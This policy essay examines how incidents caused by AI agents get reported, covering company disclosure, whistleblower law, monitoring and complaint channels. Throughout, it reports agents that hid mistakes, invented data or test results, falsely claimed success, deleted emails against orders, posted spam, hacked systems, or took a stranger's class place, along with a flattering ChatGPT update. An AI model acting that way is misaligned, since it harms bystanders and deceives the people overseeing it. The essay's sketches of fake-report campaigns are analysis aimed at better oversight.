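*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that reporting duties cover near misses as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. The duties would then cover agents like those at DSEwiki, which OpenAI had not released to anyone. GovAI also recommends rules on which data developers must preserve, more reliable attribution, independent investigations of serious cases and trials of safe harbours. These measures would address most of the complaints about the Hugging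 Face investigation. None of GovAI's seven recommendations would create a duty to inform the people harmed.

### OpenAI's disclosure rules

Where the law does not require a report, the company decides whether to make one. On 5 September, SiliconANGLE reported, OpenAI explained why it had handled its two summer incidents so differently. It treated the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident, for which there was an established procedure. It treated the wiki posts as misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended, which it had historically regarded as a question to discuss in research publications. The company added that it was still notifying others whom its models had affected in less significant ways.

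The distinction may make sense inside a laboratory, but it meant nobody told the moderator anything. Other site owners were probably in the same position. The agents also edited a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, according to Fortune (2026). They requested a single Vanderbilt University web address tens of thousands of times, and they left one user's access key in a log that anyone could read, which that user had good reason to want to know.

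On 16 September OpenAI published its promised rules, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which describes a voluntary process for tracking, investigating and disclosing such behaviour. It came with six reports on incidents from the previous six months, in which agents still in development invented data, put files on the public internet without permission and hid their mistakes. The framework covers what OpenAI will disclose, according to its own summary, although Wheatley described it as a way for users to report misalignment. Someone with a complaint would still need another way to reach the company.

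Ten days later, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. This supports the argument that reporting should start with the companies, because no complaints desk could have gathered that many cases from outsiders. The six published reports therefore covered a tiny fraction of the incidents under investigation.

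The AI researcher Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, reproduces an Axios excerpt reporting that most of the incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm. This is weak evidence that they were harmless, because a log can show that an agent posted 40 messages on a website but not that someone spent an evening deleting them. If there were 20,000 incidents and only 1% had hurt anyone, there would still be 200 cases with somebody to inform.

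Companies can also be slow to inform even victims they have identified. Fischer and Presta report that after OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI has apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

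### Reasons not to report, and agents that developers cannot see

These delays are less surprising given what a company stands to lose by reporting. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that the RAISE Act gives some of those involved an incentive to avoid reporting incidents. A report can lead to an investigation, bad publicity and lawsuits, all of which the company avoids if nobody hears about the incident. A deadline that runs from the moment of discovery also favours companies that don't look very hard for incidents.

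Penalties for failing to report, however, encourage companies to disclose incidents. Under SB 53 they can reach $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. But a large developer might well consider that cheaper than a scandal, and the state can penalize it only after learning that there was something to report. Complaints from outsiders would help, because a company is less likely to hide an incident if the victim may already have told the regulator. Matias and Zhang recommend making reports easier to file and setting strong standards for conflicts of interest.

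They also object that developers cannot observe everything their models do. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computer, where the developer has no log of what it does. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a worm, a program that spreads itself between devices, and that the worm could adapt its strategy as it spread.

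If MJ Rathbun had run on an open-weight model on its operator's own machine, the operator would have held the only complete trace and would have had the most to lose from revealing it. Requiring developers to report could not fix that problem. Matias and Zhang would extend reporting to the whole supply chain for deploying agents, which could include the companies that host agents or supply their tools, and perhaps sites such as GitHub.

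### Whistleblowers

Employees can sometimes disclose what their company doesn't. Reuters' sources, for example, revealed how long OpenAI had known about the wiki. Supporters of company reporting want people like them to have a safe, official channel.

Few people qualify for the "enhanced whistleblower protections" that SB 53 creates (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). The law covers employees of frontier developers whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across the wiki posts while fixing a test would probably not qualify. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

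A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the employee on the investigation every month. If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

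SB 53 would have done little about DSEwiki. Spam on a wiki is not a catastrophic risk, so OpenAI did not break the Act by failing to report it. The Act also does not protect anyone for talking to the press. If Reuters' sources were employees, they would have had to rely on other laws, such as California's general whistleblower statute, which covers reports to the authorities about suspected breaches of any law.

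The EU's channel is broader. In November 2025, the AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool for people with a current or past professional connection to a developer of general-purpose models. They can write in any official EU language, and they can stay anonymous while the office asks them questions and reports progress through an encrypted inbox.

Since August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors and suppliers' staff, among others, if they learned of the breach through work and had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. Authorities may not reveal a whistleblower's identity without consent, except where the law requires it for an investigation or court case. An employer that punishes a whistleblower has to prove it had another reason. The directive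 also protects people who go public in some circumstances, for example when they have already reported the breach and nobody acted.

Neither California nor the EU offers AI whistleblowers a reward, whereas the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected when their information leads to large penalties. Protection from retaliation may not be enough for someone who expects to lose a well-paid job at an AI company, and perhaps valuable shares.

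An outsider harmed by an agent does not qualify under either scheme. Shambaugh and the DSEwiki moderator had no working relationship with whoever was responsible for the agents, and they learned what they knew by being harmed. Protection from dismissal would also be useless to someone the company doesn't employ, and a whistleblower law doesn't provide the evidence or the answer that these outsiders lack.

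In the EU, an OpenAI contractor who believes the company failed to report a serious incident under Article 55 can tell the AI Office through the whistleblower tool, but the person harmed in that incident can't make the same allegation on the public complaint form, which excludes breaches of that article. This difference is rather odd, though partly justified because the contractor is more likely to know what the company reported. But the contractor may not know who was harmed, and neither the tool nor the directive requires anyone to tell the victim what the contractor reported.

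### Hotlines for AI agents

Other AI agents, which are neither outsiders nor employees, could be witnesses to some incidents. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) reported in September on two new hotlines that let AI agents report suspected misbehaviour by other agents. Such hotlines might be useful in cases like the Hugging Face intrusion. About 500 of the agents that found the message board did not join the attack, and a message from any one of them could have alerted OpenAI a week earlier.

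It is unclear whether an agent would send such a message, or whether anyone should believe it. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for achieving results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. An agent could falsely accuse another agent, or a person could pose as an agent to do so. To check the report, the hotline's staff would need the execution traces, which they would have to request from the company.

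## Whether affected people notice harms that monitoring misses

Outsiders noticed several of 2026's best-known agent incidents before the company responsible said anything. A volunteer spotted the posts on DSEwiki, the Wikimedia Foundation found agents on its own wikis, and by one account Hugging Face had to tell OpenAI about the July intrusion. But these incidents are well known partly because outsiders noticed them, so they are weak evidence of how often affected people notice harms that monitoring misses.

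### Incidents in Microsoft's AI services

Sidhu and colleagues support their case for outside reports with a figure from Microsoft. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed hundreds of thousands of incidents that Microsoft recorded between June 2020 and February 2024 in services such as Azure OpenAI, which rents out access to GPT models. People reported 38.3% of them, and automated monitors reported the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported 13.7% of incidents.

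The reports came from "engineers and customers". The study doesn't separate the two, so Microsoft's own staff could have filed most of them. It has no category for third parties, such as someone who gets unwanted email from an agent that a customer built on the service.

The figure may also fall as the services mature. Almost half (45.9%) were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. One monitor in the study raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. It would not react to a fluent but wrong answer, because the call succeeded. Users often had to report such failures. But only 14.5% of the serious incidents that the researchers examined closely involved bad output. The others were mostly slow or unavailable services and failed deployments, which have little to do with harm to strangers.

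About 6.6% of the human reports were false alarms, compared with 11.0% of the monitors' reports. But the human reports took longer to deal with, partly because monitors often attach diagnostic data and a link to a troubleshooting guide. Reports from strangers who don't know which product is at fault would probably include more false alarms and take longer to deal with than reports from engineers or paying customers.

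*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) classifies 36 public incidents involving AI systems. In 19 of them, no monitoring alert fired, and an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint revealed the problem. Monitoring missed all five incidents that involved faulty measurement of a system's performance but caught all four infrastructure failures. The sample is small, and the study counts complaints together with audits.

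*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) follows a single agent system in everyday use. Nearly all of the system's 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks kept passing while things went wrong. The system's operator, who set aside half an hour a week to look for faults, discovered about 70% of the silent failures by looking at the product as a user would. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes an attempt to automate this inspection, aimed at cases where the system turns an internal error into plausible text. So far the automated observer has been useful mainly for catching old faults that return, and it had ten silent failures of its own during development.

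People therefore probably notice some failures that software counts as successes. But everyone in these studies knew which system they were looking at and roughly what it was supposed to do, while the DSEwiki moderator knew neither.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Loss of Control Observatory counts incidents in which AI systems appear to deceive their users or act against their wishes. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it and gathers the cases from posts on X. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, explain the method and report results for the five months from 12 October 2025:

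1. Software collects posts that mention AI together with a word for deception or disobedience, or a reaction such as shock. A post must also contain an image or a link to a shared chat. This produced 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap language model discards posts that are clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the text and screenshots and gives each post a score out of 9. A score of 5 requires clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour, with innocent explanations less plausible. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
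4. The researchers remove experiments and merge posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

Two experts rated 52 posts to check the scoring. The model agreed with their joint verdict slightly more than they had agreed with each other. The total still depends heavily on where the researchers set the threshold, because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5. Only the Shambaugh case scored 8.

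The observatory counted 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 since the start of the year, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). It would be a mistake to conclude that agents became twice as badly behaved in a month. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes three things: how much people use AI, how often it causes harm per use, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. Roughly,

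*reports = uses × harm per use × chance of a report*.

Suppose people give agents 100,000 tasks in June, 1% of the tasks go wrong, and 15% of those failures lead to a post, for a total of 150 posts. If people give agents twice as many tasks in July, there will be 300 posts even though the agents fail at the same rate. The number of posts will also double if use stays level but people become twice as likely to post about a failure, perhaps after a widely reported incident such as the Hugging Face intrusion.

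Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to rule out the possibility that reported incidents rose only because people were talking more about AI. Between the first and last months of their study, incidents rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by a factor of 1.3, so more talk about AI can't easily account for the whole increase. But they accept that heavier use of agents could have contributed, and that people may have become more attentive to good evidence and more likely to share it.

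The posts also come overwhelmingly from users. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reported that software developers using AI at work posted most of the 2026 cases. The study's examples include an agent that deleted its user's emails despite repeated orders to stop, and one that invented test results. These users could see the agent's messages and screenshot them. A third party usually has no transcript and may not know to mention AI. If the DSEwiki moderator had complained on X about spam, the first search would have missed the post unless it mentioned AI and included an image or a chat link.

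*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader sample of 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms, which a language model picked out from 5.7 million posts covering January 2025 to June 2026. Some people complained about systems they did not use themselves. Delivery drivers objected to the algorithms that set their pay, job applicants to automated interviews, and patients to clinicians who had entered their details into AI tools without asking. The posts fully covered 13 of the 24 AI risks on an expert list and partly covered another eight. They also included complaints missing from the list, such as the extra work that AI creates when an employer adopts it too early.

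This is good evidence that affected people notice things experts overlook, but it is less useful for estimating how many third parties do. The language model labelled who was using the AI in each post, and only 67% of those labels were right in a checked sample, the lowest accuracy of the six labels. In another sample, about 30% of the posts it had identified as describing AI harms did not describe one. Reddit's users are also disproportionately young, male, American and well educated.

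Some of the posts suggest that users also miss a lot. Complaints about agents rose steeply in early 2026, and many described agents that confidently reported success at tasks they had failed. One agent repeatedly told a user that a system was connected and working, and the user discovered only by testing it that the agent had never set it up. Users who don't run such a test won't know there is a problem to complain about until something breaks.

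### The sycophantic ChatGPT update

The clearest case of an AI company missing a fault that the public noticed is from April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but none of the tests measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the company still finished releasing the update on 25 April.

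By Sunday, after two days of watching usage data and user feedback, OpenAI had decided something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described the public complaints as widespread. They came before the rollback and probably hastened it, although OpenAI doesn't say how much they mattered compared with its own data.

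User feedback had also helped cause the problem. The update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. These ratings show whether the user liked an answer, while a complaint can explain that a pleasant answer was dangerous. A complaint can also come from someone else, such as the wife of a man whom ChatGPT has encouraged to stop taking his medication.

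However, users were unusually well placed to notice. An enormous number of people used the same product that weekend, knew its name, and could compare its answers with those of the week before. When an agent behaves badly towards one stranger, that person has nothing to compare its behaviour with.

### Reports of side effects from vaccines and medicines

Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their method to the way medicines regulators collect reports of side effects. Those systems have run for decades, and researchers have been able to check their results against other evidence.

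In the United States, anyone can report a health problem that follows a vaccination to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), without proof that the vaccine caused it. In late May 2021, a safety group advising the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention noted that VAERS had received more reports than expected of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) in people aged 16 to 24 after a second dose of an mRNA Covid-19 vaccine. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which monitors the medical records of several large health care organisations, did not yet show an excess. Its records later confirmed an increase among young people in the week after vaccination.

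*Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US* (Oster et al., 2022) examined the VAERS reports for the nine months to August 2021. About 192 million people received an mRNA vaccine in that period, and VAERS had 1,991 reports of myocarditis, of which 1,626 met the official case definition. The rate was highest among boys aged 16 and 17 after a second Pfizer dose, at 105.9 cases per million doses. One or two cases per million would be normal in a week.

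An open channel therefore caught a rare harm, concentrated in a narrow group, before systematic monitoring did. But it isn't clear how much the patients themselves contributed. Teenagers could notice chest pain, but diagnosing myocarditis took a doctor, blood tests and a scan, and the rules required vaccine providers to report serious problems. Officials also knew how many doses people had received and how common myocarditis normally was, and nobody has comparable figures for encounters with AI agents. Everyone who reported to VAERS also knew about the vaccination, whereas many people who deal with an AI agent don't know that they have.

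The UK's Yellow Card Scheme allows a more direct comparison between affected people and experts. It has taken reports of suspected side effects from doctors since 1964 and from patients nationwide since 2005. *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions to the UK 'Yellow Card Scheme'* (Avery et al., 2011) compared 5,180 reports from patients with 20,949 from health professionals over two years. Patients typically listed three suspected reactions per report, while professionals listed two, and patients more often described how the reactions had affected their lives. The two groups reported similar proportions of serious reactions.

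The researchers then searched for signals, combinations of a drug and a reaction that turn up more often than the rest of the database would predict. They searched the professionals' reports first, then everyone's. Adding the patients' reports removed some of the professionals' signals but produced a larger number of new ones. It also pointed to 47 serious reactions missing from the drugs' official product information.

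Each of the 47 reactions is a signal, which is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the drug is to blame. Still, this is probably the best evidence that affected people add something to what experts report. It doesn't suggest that they could replace the experts, who supplied four-fifths of the reports.

### Civilian allegations against police officers

Patients choose or at least agree to take their medicines. People who complain about the police are more like third parties, because they didn't choose to deal with the officer and the officer's employer holds most of the records.

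*Good Cop, Bad Cop* (Rozema and Schanzenbach, 2019) uses more than 50,000 civilian allegations against Chicago police officers to test whether complaints identify those responsible for serious misconduct. It measures serious misconduct by civil rights litigation in which the city paid money. The 1% of officers with the worst allegation records generated almost five times as many payouts as the average officer, and more than four times as much in damages.

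Chicago upheld only a small fraction of the allegations against its officers, so most of this information came from unproven complaints. That supports the case for aggregated reporting. However, the payouts are not a fully independent check on the allegations, because lawsuits also begin with a complaint. Someone willing to file an allegation may be more willing to sue, and a city may settle a case to save money. The payouts also can't reveal misconduct against people who neither complained nor sued.

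The bigger difficulty with AI agents is linking complaints about the same agent. Chicago could add up the allegations against a named officer, but the agents on DSEwiki used thousands of names. Ten complaints about the same agent under ten names could look like ten minor nuisances. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, also reported that the developer was unknown in more than a third of the incidents in the AI Incident Database since 2023.

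### Harms that nobody reports

People who complain about police or side effects know that something happened, but people harmed by AI agents may not. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm must pass through to reach a public incident database. A small case from the Loss of Control Observatory shows how a harm can fail to get through them. An Australian gym member's OpenClaw agent removed another member from the waiting list for a popular morning class so that its user could have the place, apparently without its user's knowledge. The agent later apologised but could not restore the other member's position.

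The observatory learned of the case from a post on X. The table describes the case from the position of the person who lost the place, assuming nobody had posted about it.

| Stage | What has to happen | The person on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can tell that harm has occurred | Never hears about a place, and may assume the class stayed full |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | Would sooner suspect the gym, the booking software or their own mistake |
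| Recording | A record exists and survives | The booking system may have logged a cancellation that looks like any other |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | The gym has no reason to report a cancellation |
| Capture | A database picks up the report | A grumble at the front desk doesn't make the news |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | The AI Incident Database could accept it, since it covers alleged harm to people |

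Losses compound across the stages, so if half the harms that reached each stage made it through, only one in 64 would reach the database. A complaint form that required no proof would help with disclosure and capture, but this person would have dropped out at the first or second stage and never looked for a form.

Serious harms can go unnoticed in the same way as the loss of a place in a gym class. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. Each applicant sees only a refusal, which might have been deserved. Nobody can afford to pursue the matter, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. Similarly, an agent that answers enquiries for a landlord could ignore some applicants, who would assume the landlord was busy. The channel that Dai and colleagues propose for loan applicants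 might uncover such a pattern, but only because applicants would be asked about their experiences, whether or not they suspected the algorithm.

Other harms are too private to surface. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many conversations in the United States involved someone seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot that encouraged them or failed to discourage them. They arrived at about 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. In the AI Incident Database they found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimates are rough, since they rest largely on figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT and assume that other chatbots behave similarly. But they could be a hundred times too high and the database would still have missed almost everything. Only the companies had data on the conversations, and without it nobody could have made the estimate. (It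 also suggests that the chatbots improved, because the number of conversations about self-harm roughly tripled while the bad responses rose by two-thirds.)

Someone other than the victim has to notice harms like these. A company can search its logs, and a researcher can send a landlord's agent a hundred matched enquiries and compare the replies. In the gym case, a simple email from the booking system might have been enough. If it had told the person on the waiting list that another member's AI agent had removed them, they would have known that something had gone wrong, that an agent was involved, and whom to ask.

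## How false, mistaken and coordinated reports distort the picture

Complaints can also overstate harm, when people report harms that an agent didn't cause or that never happened. Some of these people are honestly mistaken. Others want money, want to hurt a competitor, or file in bulk to make a problem or an opinion look more common than it is. The choice of filter should depend on why a report is false. A deposit may deter someone seeking a small payout, but a company trying to ruin a rival can treat it as a business expense. An identity check doesn't stop a real person from filing a mistaken report.

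### Bug reports at curl

In April 2019, the project behind curl, a free file-transfer tool found in phones, cars and most other connected devices, began paying for reports of security flaws. Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, says the programme has led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. The share of reports that described a real vulnerability fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025, as people submitted a growing number of worthless AI-written reports.

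The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, it blamed the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives" to make up problems in bad faith. Some of the reporters were probably sincere, and Stenberg suspected that AI tools had misled them. Disproving a false report takes up a maintainer's time even when the reporter is sincere.

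Bounties don't fully explain the rise in reports to curl. HackerOne, which ran curl's bounty programme, gave Stenberg figures for other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails. The number of reports to those projects had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply.

Curl received fewer reports after it ended its rewards. In March it went back to taking reports through HackerOne, still without paying for them. The volume rose again, but the reports were much better. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, announced in April that the junk reports had stopped. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos*, the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back at 15% to 16%, although nearly every report still showed signs of help from AI. Curl dropped the rewards while AI tools were improving, so it's hard to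 tell which change did more to improve the reports.

Even good reports contain a lot of honest error. According to Stenberg (2026), about 43% of reports in the earlier part of 2026 described ordinary bugs rather than security problems. One batch of 45 findings from an AI tool contained five vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs and three things that weren't bugs. The remaining finding had the problem backwards, so following its advice would have created the weakness it described. Some mistakes were partly the curl project's fault. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, counted seven reports in a week, only one of them accurate, and noted that several recent reports had resulted from unclear documentation.

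Accurate reports can also overwhelm a small team. By the middle of 2026, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. The maintainers took no vulnerability reports in July, and Stenberg (2026) called this possibly their best decision in a long while. But the pause would have delayed a report like the one a researcher at Anthropic sent about six weeks after it ended, which described a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a victim's computer.

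On 26 October the project began asking people to report less serious flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them, as Stenberg explained. A body that takes complaints about AI agents could not easily do the same, because a complaint about harassment or a leaked document contains details the complainant doesn't want strangers to read.

### Fake comments to the US communications regulator

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. Of the 22 million comments it received, 18 million were fake, according to the New York attorney general's investigation, reported in Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

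Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* reports that about 8.5 million of the fake comments used real people's names and details without their knowledge or consent. The broadband industry paid for the campaign that produced them. One comment supported the repeal in the name of Kenneth Langsam of Nassau, New York, who had died seven years earlier (quoted in beSpacific's *Fake Comments*, 2021).

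The campaign was a mass filing in which marketing firms committed fraud for money. The industry had hired the firms to find people willing to put their names to comments. Instead, the firms copied names and addresses they already had and falsely claimed that those people had agreed, and one firm used information stolen in a data breach, according to Fortune (2021). Three firms agreed to pay $4.4 million. The attorney general criticised the campaign's organisers for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's involvement.

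Another 7.7 million comments apparently came from a single college student in California who wanted to keep the rules, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. The two opposing sets of fakes were similar in size, but the FCC still couldn't tell from the totals what the remaining four million people thought.

Fake complaints could do more damage than fake comments, because an official can weigh the argument in a comment regardless of who sent it. A complaint asserts that something happened to a particular person, so it has no value if that person doesn't exist or never wrote it.

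### Two people and 14,000 tips

A few people can distort a total by filing many reports, even if nobody lies. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received 12,322 whistleblower tips in its 2022 financial year and about 24,980 in 2024, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024). Two people sent more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips. The table combines the firm's totals with figures from Carlton Fields, another law firm, and from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

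| Financial year | All tips | From the two people | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | about 7,000 | about 11,000 |
| 2024 | about 24,980 | over 14,000 | about 11,000 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 12,000 | about 15,000 |

In 2024 the total rose by more than a third, while tips from everyone else stayed level. In 2025 the total rose by 8%, while tips from everyone else rose by roughly a third. The total therefore overstated the growth in tips from everyone else in 2024 and understated it in 2025.

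When the SEC announced its 2024 results (SEC (2024)), it said it had received 45,130 tips, complaints and referrals that year, the most ever, and disclosed in the same sentence that two people had sent more than 14,000 of them. It doesn't say that those tips were false. It could disclose the two people's share because it knew who had sent each report. The simplest protection against this sort of distortion is to count people as well as reports.

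Complaints to the CFPB, the US consumer finance agency, doubled in 2025, but the increase is harder to interpret. Some of the new complaints could reflect real problems, and some could be made up. Some could also come from businesses that file disputes for many customers at once, which is legitimate when the customers' credit reports contain real errors. The totals don't show how much each contributed.

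### Complaints against a rival

Copyright complaints show how a business might use a complaint channel against competitors. Google removes web pages from its search results when it receives a valid copyright notice. In 2023 it sued a group it accused of opening dozens of accounts and sending thousands of false notices about competitors' pages. Google said the scheme relied on it acting on notices before anyone had proved them.

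No comparable case involving AI agents is publicly known, but the attack would be easy. A company that sells customer-service agents could have an AI write a hundred different false accounts of a rival's agent lying about refunds. It could also pose as a customer, provoke the rival's agent into breaking a rule, and file a complaint with a genuine record of the breach.

An attacker could also trick honest people into making mistaken complaints. Anyone could have signed the posts on DSEwiki with names alluding to OpenAI. If a rival had sent its own agents there under those names, the moderator might have complained in good faith about the wrong company. In that case, checking OpenAI's own logs or signed web traffic would help more than any check on the moderator.

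### A test for patterns in reports

The reporting channel that Dai and Raji's team proposes depends on distinguishing real patterns from chance. Some of the same researchers had already developed a test for this in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025). The test checks whether a system harms one group of people more than average, when the only evidence is who reports harm.

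The test compares two percentages, the group's share of the people who use or encounter the system and its share of the reports. Suppose a group makes up 10% of a bank's loan applicants and sends 17.5% of the complaints. Its members are then 1.75 times as likely to complain as the average applicant. They may suffer more harm, or they may just be readier to complain about it. The relationship is

*relative risk = (share of reports ÷ share of population) ÷ (group's reports per harm ÷ average reports per harm)*,

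where the relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate.

Nobody knows how readily each group complains, so the administrator has to assume an upper limit, *b*, on the second ratio. If the first ratio is at least β, the relative risk is then at least β/*b*. In the paper's example, β is 1.75 and *b* is 1.25, so the group suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average.

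A few early reports could push a group over the line by luck, so the test raises an alarm only when the group's count exceeds the line by a margin. The margin allows for chance, the number of groups and the administrator checking again after every report. If reports arrive independently, the administrator can keep the risk of ever flagging a group that is below the line within a chosen limit, such as 10%.

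Dai and colleagues first tried the test on reports of myocarditis after Covid-19 vaccination, in the order the US reporting system VAERS received them. They set β at 2 and used three versions of the test. Depending on the version, the test raised an alarm for men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, between 22 February and 28 March 2021. It raised one for boys aged 12 to 17 in May, after 241 to 530 reports. The safety group that advised the US government noted an excess among young people only in late May.

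The comparison flatters the test, because the researchers knew what to look for. They kept only the reports that mentioned myocarditis, and in February 2021 somebody would have had to suspect that condition before running the test. (They point out that published case studies might have prompted this.)

The mortgage experiment is closer to complaints about AI, since many of its reports are mistaken. It used real decisions from 2019 by three large American lenders, sorted applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and simulated who would complain. An applicant counted as harmed if they were refused a loan even though their debts were low relative to their income. People with heavy debts could complain too, although the bank may have had good reason to turn them down. The table gives average results for the version of the test the researchers recommend.

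| Who complains after a refusal | Reports before an alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of the flagged group | Reports before an alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of the flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people in good financial health | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people in poor financial health | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test flagged groups that really were worse off, even when most complaints came from people with weak cases. But it flagged groups sooner when the complaints were weaker, so a quick result doesn't mean the evidence is good. It also needed far more reports when it required a larger disparity before flagging a group. One of the faster versions did badly in one setting, where the groups it flagged had an average risk only 5% above normal.

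These results suggest that the test can work despite many honest mistakes. The simulated complainants were often wrong, but each decided independently whether to complain, and none was trying to make a particular group stand out.

### How fake reports defeat the test

Return to the group that makes up 10% of applicants, and suppose it suffers no more harm than anyone else. It sends 100 of the first 1,000 honest reports, exactly its share. Someone then adds *x* fake reports in the group's name. Its share reaches 17.5% when

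*(100 + x) / (1,000 + x) = 0.175*,

which gives an *x* of about 91. With 91 fakes, the group has 191 of 1,091 reports, and an administrator who trusts the assumption about *b* would conclude that it suffers at least 40% more harm than average.

The fakes have raised the group's reports per harm to 1.91 times the honest level and the overall figure to 1.09 times, so the ratio between them is now 1.75. The mathematics still works if *b* is 1.75 instead of 1.25, because β/*b* is then 1, which is correct. But the administrator can't tell from the reports alone that *b* has changed.

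The researchers have a second version of the reasoning that allows for false reports directly. It measures how often members of the group report when harmed (*T*) and when not harmed (*F*), each as a multiple of the population's average reporting rate. As long as *T* is greater than *F*, the share of the group that suffered harm is at least

*(β − F) / (T − F)*.

If β is 1.5, *T* is 2 and *F* is 1, at least half of the group has suffered harm. If a campaign raises *F* to 1.5, the minimum falls to zero, and the alarm no longer shows that anyone was harmed. Here too, the administrator has to guess *F*.

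The safety margin raises the number of fake reports an attacker needs, but not by much. With ten groups, a 10% cap on false alarms and the most cautious version of the test, adding 91 fakes to the 1,000 honest reports would not trigger the alarm, but adding 184 would. An attacker who gets in first needs far fewer, because the same formula triggers the alarm if the first six reports the channel receives all come from this group. The margin guards only against false alarms caused by chance. Six reports in a row from a tenth of the population would be extremely unlikely by chance, but one person with six email addresses could send them. An administrator can require a minimum number of reports before any alarm, as the researchers did for one version, but an attacker can then send more.

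Fake complaints can also hide a real problem. Suppose a group with 10% of the applicants suffers twice the average harm and sends 200 of the 1,000 honest reports. If the bank adds 143 fake complaints from other groups, the group's share of all reports drops just below 17.5%. As long as the bank keeps adding about one fake for every seven honest reports, the test will probably never raise an alarm.

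Applying the test to agents that affect third parties first requires knowing each group's share of the people who encounter those agents, and nobody has such figures.

### How many upheld claims would be true

A body that checks each claim separately doesn't have to rely on totals, but it will make mistakes. An experiment by Hua and colleagues gives some idea of how often. They tested verifiable agent insurance, which pays users automatically when a log shows a broken promise. They caught 63.6% of the runs with a violation and wrongly flagged 6.7% of those without one.

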